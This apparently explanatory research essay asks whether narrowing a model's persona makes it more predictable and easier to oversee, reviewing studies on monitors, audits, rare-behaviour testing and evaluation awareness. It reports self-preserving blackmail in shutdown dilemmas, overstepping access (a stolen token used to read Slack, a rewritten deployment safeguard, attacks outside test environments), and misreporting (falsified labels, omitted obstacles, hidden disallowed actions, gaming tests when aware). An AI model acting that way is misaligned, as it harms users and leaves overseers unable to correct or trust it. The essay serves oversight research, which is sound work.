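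Suppose a tester asks two models "Should the museum charge for entry?" in many different wordings. Model A says yes 70% of the time, whatever the wording. Model B always says yes to half of the wordings and always no to the other half, with no pattern that the tester can see.

| | Entropy for one wording | Correct guesses, known wording | Correct guesses, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.88 bits | 70% | 70% |
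| Model B | 0 bits | 100% | 50% |

Model B always gives the same answer to the same prompt, but it is harder to predict than Model A when the wording changes. Prediction can be harder still in unfamiliar situations. For example, a program that looks up each answer in a table of random entries has zero entropy on every prompt, but seeing a thousand of its answers doesn't help predict its answer to a new prompt. Predicting new behaviour requires a model's answers to different prompts to be related, and entropy measured one prompt at a time doesn't show whether they are.

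### Rewording the prompt

In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the variation in a model's answers comes from the wording of the question. They used 1,000 questions from each of two question-answering datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and drew 12 answers per question, split evenly among paraphrases of it. They then converted the answers to vectors and divided the variance into variance within each paraphrase and variance between paraphrases.

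The Llama 2 7B chat model was more sensitive to rewording than its base model, although it had been through training that usually makes repeated answers more alike. With two paraphrases per question, wording accounted for 38% of the variance in the chat model's TriviaQA answers and 34% in the base model's. On Natural Questions, the shares were 32.1% and 25.5%. Cox and colleagues estimate that a model unaffected by wording would score about 17%, because small samples of answers always differ a little by chance.

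These figures are shares of each model's own variance. If the chat model's total variance were half the base model's, its 38% would be a smaller absolute shift than the base model's 34%. The gap between the shares also shrinks to about one percentage point with six paraphrases. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the result may not hold for current models.

In the same experiment, the researchers also used the variance of the answers to predict which ones were wrong. Spreading the 12 samples over six paraphrases instead of using a single wording raised the AUROC for the chat model on TriviaQA from 0.79 to 0.84, while the base model's stayed at about 0.88. Twelve similar answers from the chat model to one wording were a misleading guide to how it would answer the question in general.

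Later findings on sensitivity to rewording are mixed. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) found that models with conventional instruction tuning were often more sensitive than their base models, and Llama 3 8B was more sensitive with every training dataset tried. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that instruction tuning raises average performance but leaves most of the sensitivity in place.

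Training on a single task can reduce a model's sensitivity to how instructions are worded. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, trained Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, then measured how much their scores varied across paraphrased instructions. Supervised fine-tuning cut the standard deviation by 54% to 71% in the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models, but had no clear effect in the 8-billion-parameter model, where sensitivity was already much lower. A model's score can also stay steady while its answers change, since it could get 80% right under two wordings but make different mistakes each time.

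There is no good reason to assume that a model with a narrower default will respond more consistently to rewording, so the effect has to be measured for each model. One of Choi's experiments suggests that the scoring method also matters. In a test on product searches, sensitivity seemed to rise after fine-tuning when the 8-billion-parameter model wrote its answers freely, but not when Choi compared the probabilities of the two permitted labels.

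### Is there only one persona?

The best evidence that fine-tuning concentrates behaviour on one persona comes from ordinary chats. For example, when Kumar and colleagues collected advice from three commercial assistants, at least 91% of the replies took the same comforting, constructive approach. But an assistant may behave differently when it works as an agent, using tools and making decisions with less supervision.

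Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that it could blackmail him. The researchers think the model treated such prompts as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AI characters, many of them from science fiction. Most of the training meant to make Claude 4 helpful and harmless had consisted of chats without agentic tool use.

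A test in which Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research supports this explanation. The model misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. It still misbehaved quite often under its own name, so leaving the Claude persona can't be the whole cause.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that a model's stated beliefs differ depending on whether it is asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think. The difference remained after they trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, and it appeared even in Claude Opus 4.5. They conclude that the model doesn't fully attach to the Claude persona. Together with persona drift in long conversations, these results suggest that a model can have a very narrow default persona where developers usually test it and a different one elsewhere.

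### Do a persona's traits hang together?

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. The best-known case is models trained to insert security holes into code. According to the persona selection model, this training selects a malicious character. Emergent misalignment is some of the best evidence that traits tend to occur together in a model.

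It doesn't prove that the model has adopted a character, though. A single internal feature for "bad answers", shared across many topics, could have the same effect.

Emergent misalignment also shows that coherence makes some predictions more fragile. Suppose that a further round of training has a 5% chance of spoiling a model's behaviour in each of 100 areas. The expected number of failures is five, whether or not the areas are independent. If they are independent, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one goes wrong. If they all depend on one persona, there is a 95% chance that nothing goes wrong and a 5% chance that everything does. In the coherent model, a test in one area reveals the state of the others, but a prediction made before the training can fail everywhere at once. The change that causes this may be small. In earlier work, Soligo and colleagues caused broad misalignment with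 a minimal update to one middle layer.

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) tested how predictably such changes spread. They used supervised fine-tuning to give five instruction-tuned models either an unsafe persona, which gives dangerous advice, or a sycophantic one. Each run's training examples covered a single subject, such as medicine or extreme sports. A judge model then measured how often the persona appeared in answers about that subject and about others, such as cooking, cybersecurity and home repairs.

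The two rates followed a simple relationship:

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage to a position on a standard normal distribution, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. β is the slope of the line here, not the KL coefficient. With invented values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would give them to 31% of questions about home repairs, and a model that gives them to 90% of medical questions would give them to 61% of home repair questions.

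For each of 14 pairs of subjects, one line fitted all five models and many training settings, with an R² of at least 0.9. Fitting the line on four models and predicting the fifth was a harder test, and gave a median R² of 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. Sycophancy was about as common on new subjects as on the training subject.

One exception was Olmo 3 7B, which had a slope of 0.16 when trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, while the other models' slopes were between 0.39 and 0.66. Training different layers also changed the slope. For unsafe advice, training only the last three layers gave a slope of 0.37 from medicine to home repairs, compared with 0.63 for the first three. So two models can give equally bad medical advice but differ in how bad their other advice is.

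This is good evidence that a trait carries over from one subject to another in a regular way, but it gives the predictability argument only limited support. To fit a line, researchers must already have tested other models on the new subject, so the method can't cover a situation nobody has thought of. Each experiment also followed one trait across subjects and didn't check whether different traits go together. All the models were assistants that the researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, so the study doesn't show whether a narrower range makes a model more predictable.

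### What a model's self-description predicts

Han and colleagues found that questionnaires often fail to predict a model's behaviour, even when a prompt has assigned the trait. A questionnaire should be an easy way to predict behaviour if a persona's traits are consistent with one another.

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, suspected that the questionnaires were partly to blame. Even in people, broad traits such as agreeableness predict specific actions poorly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. They therefore also asked 11 models about the specific behaviour in each task, with tasks measuring risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. For a gambling game, for instance, they asked whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully.

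When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour, which is within the range for people. This average leaves out implicit bias, where theory predicts a mismatch. On all four tasks, the correlation ranged from +0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The broad traits barely predicted behaviour. Only 3 of 88 correlations were statistically significant, and 2 of those were in the wrong direction.

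When the questions and the task are in the same conversation, however, the model's earlier answers are in its context, so it can act consistently with them. When they were in separate conversations, the connection between answers and behaviour remained for implicit bias and honesty but largely disappeared for sycophancy. The researchers think training firmly fixes some behaviours, while the prompt largely determines others. Assigning the model a persona made its self-descriptions more consistent between conversations but didn't make its behaviour match them.

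These correlations compare runs of the same model, so they can't detect a trait that never varies. But the sycophancy result is still a problem for the predictability argument, because sycophancy wasn't stable across conversations. Even an accurate description of the persona wouldn't help much in predicting behaviour that depends mostly on the prompt.

### How far training carries over

A developer who trains a model to behave in a certain way needs to know where else it will behave that way. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2026) proposes that a shared default persona influences a model's behaviour even when a prompt assigns another one. If so, the effects of training should spread widely when it changes the default and stay local when it changes only an assigned persona.

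In one reported case at OpenAI, training rewarded a chatbot for metaphors about creatures when its prompt asked for a nerdy persona. The habit spread to other personas, and the chatbot mentioned goblins in conversations where they didn't belong.

To test the idea, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to mention goblins, reason more briefly, flatter users or cheat on coding tests. They trained each base model separately for each behaviour under each of 15 system prompts, producing 120 models. They measured narrowness as the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under the other prompts. If a model mentions goblins in 90% of answers under its training prompt and an average of 30% under the others, its narrowness is 60 points.

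The paper also measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activations from their default position before training. The further a prompt was from the default, the more narrowly the behaviour generalised, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. (The abstract describes this as a correlation with similarity to the default, but the results show a correlation with distance.) A habit learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while habits learned under some other prompts mostly appeared only under those prompts.

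Another experiment came close to deliberately narrowing a model's persona range. The researchers trained a model to respond under a "playful" prompt as it did with no prompt, which removed most of the distance between the two personas. They then taught it new behaviours under the playful prompt. The narrowness of sycophancy fell from 26.0 to 5.6 points, and that of goblin mentions fell from 61.9 to 51.3. The effect was usually smaller when they made the playful persona resemble a different character instead.

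If this holds more generally, a narrower persona range would make behaviour under one prompt a better guide to behaviour under others. It would also make unwanted side effects of later training spread further. But these are small models with deliberately planted habits, and a correlation of 0.72 leaves about half the variation unexplained.

Anthropic's experience with larger models is mixed. To reduce Claude's misbehaviour in the fictional dilemmas, Kutasov and colleagues first trained it on thousands of similar dilemmas where the AI behaves well. The misbehaviour rate fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example responses also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data.

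A very different dataset, about 28 times smaller, produced the same improvement. In its examples, the *user* faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. The resulting model also did better on a broader, automated test of misbehaviour than the models trained on dilemmas like those in the original test. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

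Teaching a model how a good character reasons changed what it did in a new setting, and the predictability argument depends on this kind of transfer. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained directly on dilemmas, almost never chose blackmail in the test but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A tester who saw only its consistent good behaviour in the blackmail scenario would have been too optimistic about how it behaved in those other situations.

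Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that training on the dilemmas may have carried over so poorly because it changed a local persona rather than the default, but their experiments were far from Claude's scale. Anthropic still thinks it needs better tools to predict the effects of training. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) lists anticipating how training will shape a model's alignment among the tasks that increasingly require interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. The post also reports notable unwanted behaviour by Claude and other AI systems, including cyber exploits against real people and systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions.

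### What a direct test would compare

None of these studies measures whether people can predict a narrower model better than a wider one. A direct test would use several versions of one model, such as the base model, the SFT version and RLHF versions with different KL coefficients. Forecasters would read a fixed number of answers from each version, then give probabilities for what it will do next. They would make separate forecasts for the same prompts, reworded prompts, and unfamiliar situations such as a task with tools.

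The scoring should separate the model's randomness from the forecasters' mistakes. If p is the model's true distribution over possible actions and f is the forecast, the average penalty under a logarithmic score is

−Σ p log₂ f = H(p) + KL(p ‖ f)

Fine-tuning usually lowers the entropy H(p), which improves the total score even if forecasters understand the model no better. The KL term measures their error. Suppose a base model complies with an odd request half the time and refuses the other half, and forecasters correctly say 50:50. The penalty is 1 bit, all from entropy. If the tuned model always refuses, its entropy is zero, but if forecasters gave refusal a 10% chance, the penalty is 3.3 bits, all from their error.

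The test also needs a control for sharpening, which could again be a base model sharpened to the tuned model's entropy. If forecasters predicted both models equally well in unfamiliar situations, the lower entropy would explain any improvement, rather than the tuned model's persona.

Each comparison should use several prompt wordings. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested how well several models could judge who wrote different kinds of text, and made 18 comparisons between a post-trained model and its base model. Post-training changed the score by 0.43 on average, but moving the question to the start of the prompt changed the measured effect by 0.30. Post-training lowered the score in 14 of the 18 comparisons with the original prompt, but only 8 showed a drop with all three prompts tested.

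Finally, researchers could train each version a little more on an unrelated task and check which of the old forecasts still hold. If the forecasts for the narrowest model are the most accurate before this training but fail in the most areas after it, a narrower range makes a model easier to predict only until someone trains it again.

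## Does a narrower range make a model easier to oversee?

Oversight means people or other models checking a model's behaviour. Before release, this is mostly tests and audits. During use, monitoring software scans what the model writes and does, and sends suspicious cases to a person. Predicting the model's behaviour helps with all of this, but it isn't enough. A developer might know that a model will leak a password in about one task in 10,000 without knowing which tasks.

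### A norm to measure against

Unusual behaviour is easier to spot when normal behaviour is uniform. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 in every million replies are harmful, and that a monitor flags every reply that doesn't sound like the Assistant, including all the harmful ones. If 10% of the harmless replies are also out of character, the monitor flags about 100,000 replies, of which about 1 in 1,000 is harmful. If only 0.1% are, it flags about 1,100, which a small team could read, and about 1 in 11 is harmful.

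Overseers can also look for departures from the norm in a model's internal activity. Anthropic describes monitoring this activity along the Assistant Axis to detect when the model starts drifting towards another character. Distance from the Assistant correlated only moderately with harmful answers on the next turn, so such a monitor would warn of some harmful answers but miss many others.

A bigger problem is harmful behaviour that is *in* character. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had the new model redo the last turn of each in a simulated workspace. A monitor flagged 34 of the results as serious, meaning a reasonable user wouldn't expect the behaviour and would strongly object to it. In one case, the user had asked about duplicate notifications, and the model extracted a secret token from a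 running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it rewrote a deployment safeguard to get an emergency change through.

OpenAI attributes misbehaviour in coding mostly to the model being too eager to finish the task and reading the user's instructions too permissively. Both are faults of a keen assistant, so a monitor that looks for a different persona would probably miss them.

A narrow default should also mean fewer harmful replies, because it gives little probability to cruel or manipulative characters. This benefit doesn't require anyone to detect a problem, but it lasts only until something in the conversation brings out another character. In the models used to map the Assistant Axis, one prompt was often enough to do that.

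### Auditing one character

An alignment audit is a systematic search a model for aims its developer didn't intend. If nearly all of the model's behaviour comes from one persona, auditors have one character to study. Marks and colleagues give three reasons to expect audits of a network's internals to remain tractable if the persona selection model is right.

First, dangerous behaviour should come from familiar traits, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, so auditors know roughly what to look for. Second, the network should represent deception by the Assistant much as it represents deception by people in its pretraining text, which gives researchers plenty of examples for building a detector. Third, these representations may be active while the model misbehaves. Marks and colleagues cite a study of versions of GPT-4o that fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned. The internal feature that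 most strongly controlled the misbehaviour was also active on quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents.

The argument mainly supports detectors for traits that somebody has already thought of. Anthropic uses such detectors in its pre-release audits, for a list of traits that includes deception. The argument also assumes that the persona explains most of the model's behaviour. If the harm came from a mechanism that switches between personas, each persona could pass an audit. Marks and colleagues warn that representations left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than ones learned later, so current research may make the model's internals look more familiar than they are.

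None of the three reasons requires a narrow range, though. A model with ten human-like personas would also have familiar traits and reused representations. Narrowing only shortens the list of characters to check, and not by much if prompts can still elicit the others.

The other characters can be useful to auditors. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what the objective was. Three teams found the objective. The fourth had no access to the model's weights or training data. One technique that worked was to have the model write the user's side of the conversation, because the simulated user sometimes revealed information that the Assistant wouldn't. This technique would not have worked if training had left the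 model able to speak only as the Assistant.

### When bad behaviour becomes rare

As with pass@k, a behaviour that appears in a share p of conversations has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of showing up at least once in n random tests. For a 95% chance, a tester needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

At a rate of 1%, that is about 300 conversations. At 0.01%, it is about 30,000, and a million conversations with users would still contain about 100 cases.

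All else equal, 100 cases are much better than 10,000, but all else isn't equal if developers fix what they find. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 test conversations and completely fixes any behaviour that appears in them even once. If a behaviour has probability p of appearing in each conversation, the expected number of cases left in a million conversations is 1,000,000 × p × (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰.

| Rate of the behaviour | Tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Cases per million, no testing | Chance that 3,000 tests miss it | Expected cases per million after testing |
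|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 10,000 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 100 | 74% | 74 |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 10 | 97% | 10 |

In this example, training that lowers the rate of the behaviour from 1% to 0.01% leaves users slightly worse off, because the developer would have caught and fixed the more common behaviour. Lowering the rate further to 0.001% helps again. Users are worst off when the rate is about one in 3,000, which is one divided by the number of tests. The table exaggerates the value of finding a problem, because real fixes are rarely complete. But the middle rows show a real danger for a model that behaves well almost all the time, which is that its bad behaviour can be rare enough to escape testing and still common enough to affect users.

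Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, measured such rates when it evaluated GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI. In a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, the older GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, while GPT-6 Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. If Apollo had run GPT-6 Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsified labels. GPT-6 Astra also falsified none in another 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that false labels would cause. That is an excellent result, but it is still compatible with a true rate of 150 cases per million runs.

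OpenAI's own simulation had the same problem on a larger scale. The 34 serious flags are a rate of 0.063%, so a 1,000-task test would have had about an even chance of producing none. GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 flags on the same tasks. These comparisons show that an overseer needs many samples once a model is fairly well behaved, but they don't isolate the effect of narrowing, because OpenAI changed many things between the two models, from the pretraining data to the grading used in reinforcement learning.

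Overseers don't have to sample conversations at random. A misbehavior rate of 0.01% might mean that every conversation carries a tiny risk, or that the model always misbehaves in a kind of conversation that makes up one in 10,000. In the second case, an auditor who guesses the right kind of conversation needs only one sample. Research on persona drift suggests some places to start, such as long emotional conversations and questions about the model's inner experience.

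Forecasting can help too. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that each query will produce a given behaviour. The largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries. For example, with invented numbers, if the largest is 0.001% among 100 queries, 0.01% among 1,000 and 0.1% among 10,000, it should be around 1% among 100,000. Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, on behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis. Someone still has to name the behaviour in advance, which is hardest when the behaviour is unexpected.

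### One model checking another

An overseer who can't check every answer has to decide which ones to check. Disagreement between repeated answers is a simple guide, but post-training can remove it, as the answer-cluster experiment on Qwen3 showed. Rewording the question between samples partly helps. A developer who has kept the base model could also compare its answers with the assistant's, and send a question to a person if the assistant always gives the same answer but the base model's answers vary.

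The other common approach is to have a second model check the first. This works best when the two make different mistakes. Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of questions, and the checker accepts an answer only if it matches the checker's own. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions, so the checker accepts a wrong answer on at most 1% of questions. If the checker is wrong on half of the questions that the first model gets wrong, it could accept a wrong answer on up to 5%.

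Simple agreement differs little between the two cases. Two independent models with 90% accuracy are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). In the second case, this rises only to 90%, although the models share five times as many errors. Correcting for the agreement expected by chance makes the overlap clearer, giving (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44 for the second pair and 0 for the independent pair.

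*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses a more refined measure of this kind that also accounts for the probabilities models assign to their answers. It found that models acting as judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own, and that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models become more capable. Together, these findings are a concern for oversight, because people rely on AI judges most when a model's errors are too hard for people to find.

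It is less clear that narrower personas are responsible. More capable models share much of their training data and methods, and two models can make the same mistake about chemistry without sharing a persona. Persona should matter more on questions of judgement. When three companies' assistants comfort nearly everyone who asks for advice, a checker with the same manner is unlikely to flag that someone needed to be challenged. Different companies' assistants also give similar answers to open-ended requests, which supports this.

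Developers often check a model using other models from the same family. OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking to read GPT-6 Astra's reasoning for signs that it was thinking about how it would be graded, and GPT-5.6 Sol to judge whether the simulated coding tasks looked real. But in an Anthropic experiment with Petri, its automated auditing tool, two models from different companies conducted the audits, and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each judged every transcript independently. Using several companies' models should help, though the judges are probably less independent of each other than three people from different professions would be.

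A model checking an answer should also get that answer in the user's turn, because post-trained models are more confident in answers that appear in their own turn. A second model isn't needed where a program can run the code or check the arithmetic.

### Models that can tell they are being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that can tell tests from ordinary use could express the same careful Assistant persona in every test and a different persona elsewhere. A measure of default spread would still be zero on every test prompt, so the developer would learn only how the model behaves in tests.

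OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests. Some of the evidence comes from suppressing this awareness and repeating the test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes how Anthropic suppressed the internal features associated with the awareness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its improvement. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo describes a similar experiment, in which covert behaviour increased after researchers removed references to being evaluated from a model's reasoning.

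Hobbhahn also suggests that evaluation awareness can come from different stages of training. In Claude Sonnet 4.5 it seems to have come mostly from alignment fine-tuning, and in an earlier experimental model from reinforcement learning for capabilities. If that is right, the training meant to give a model a firm, well-behaved persona may also teach it to recognise when developers are checking for that persona.

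How much awareness distorts a test depends on how often the model is aware. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it knows it is being tested, and misbehaves at rate b otherwise. If it is aware in a share a of the tests, the observed rate is (1 − a)b. Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning-effort setting, and in 50.6% at the maximum. If the model was aware in 41.1% of the tests with false labels, the observed rate of 0.17% would imply that b is only 0.29%. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and if it was aware in 99% of the runs, b would be 17%. Apollo concluded that its low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

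Test awareness is less of a problem in OpenAI's simulated coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed signs of awareness, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, so awareness stated in the reasoning can't account for the improvement. The simulation was also fairly convincing. When the judge model had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

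OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but showed more signs of evaluation awareness and more often omitted known obstacles from reports on its own work. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that similar scores mean developers are losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models become more aware of being tested. That may be true, but a model could also get better at recognising tests without behaving differently in them.

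Awareness of being tested can even make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 samples, the model took malicious actions outside the challenge, such as trying to get harmful code into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The model often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly noticed flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly worked out that the environment was simulated, the results overstate the danger. But models from other companies have attacked real environments after wrongly calling parts of them simulated, so this possibility is a poor reason to worry less about the attacks.

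The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. In the Petri experiment, Anthropic rewrote implausible scenarios by hand and added a classifier to catch unrealistic details. Both changes reduced evaluation awareness across the ten models it tested. Tests can also replay real tasks, as OpenAI's did. Monitoring a model after release largely avoids the problem because the use is real.

### Different uses, different ranges

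A narrow default suits an agent that can spend money, change files or deploy code. Its users want the same caution every time, and a reviewer reading its logs needs to know how it normally behaves. A narrow default also suits a customer-service assistant, since few people would want a bank's chatbot to have a 1% chance of answering in a different persona.

It is less clear how much variety advice needs. Someone deciding whether to leave a job may benefit from hearing both a sympathetic answer and a blunt one, but an assistant can give both on request without choosing a character at random. Survey simulation needs the most variety, because the distribution of answers is the result the user wants.

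Oversight also needs variety. Auditors increasingly use models to write test scenarios and play the users in them. If an assistant model plays every user, the simulated users may be less varied than the people who will use the model after release. A base model, alone or together with a tuned one, would probably represent those people better. Similarly, a panel of models that check outputs gains more from adding models with different training than from adding copies of the same one.

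A developer can therefore release a model with a narrow default and use more varied models to test it. The choice is harder within a single model, because the ability to adopt other personas lets an auditor question a simulated user but also lets an ordinary user prompt the model to play a character that gives harmful answers.
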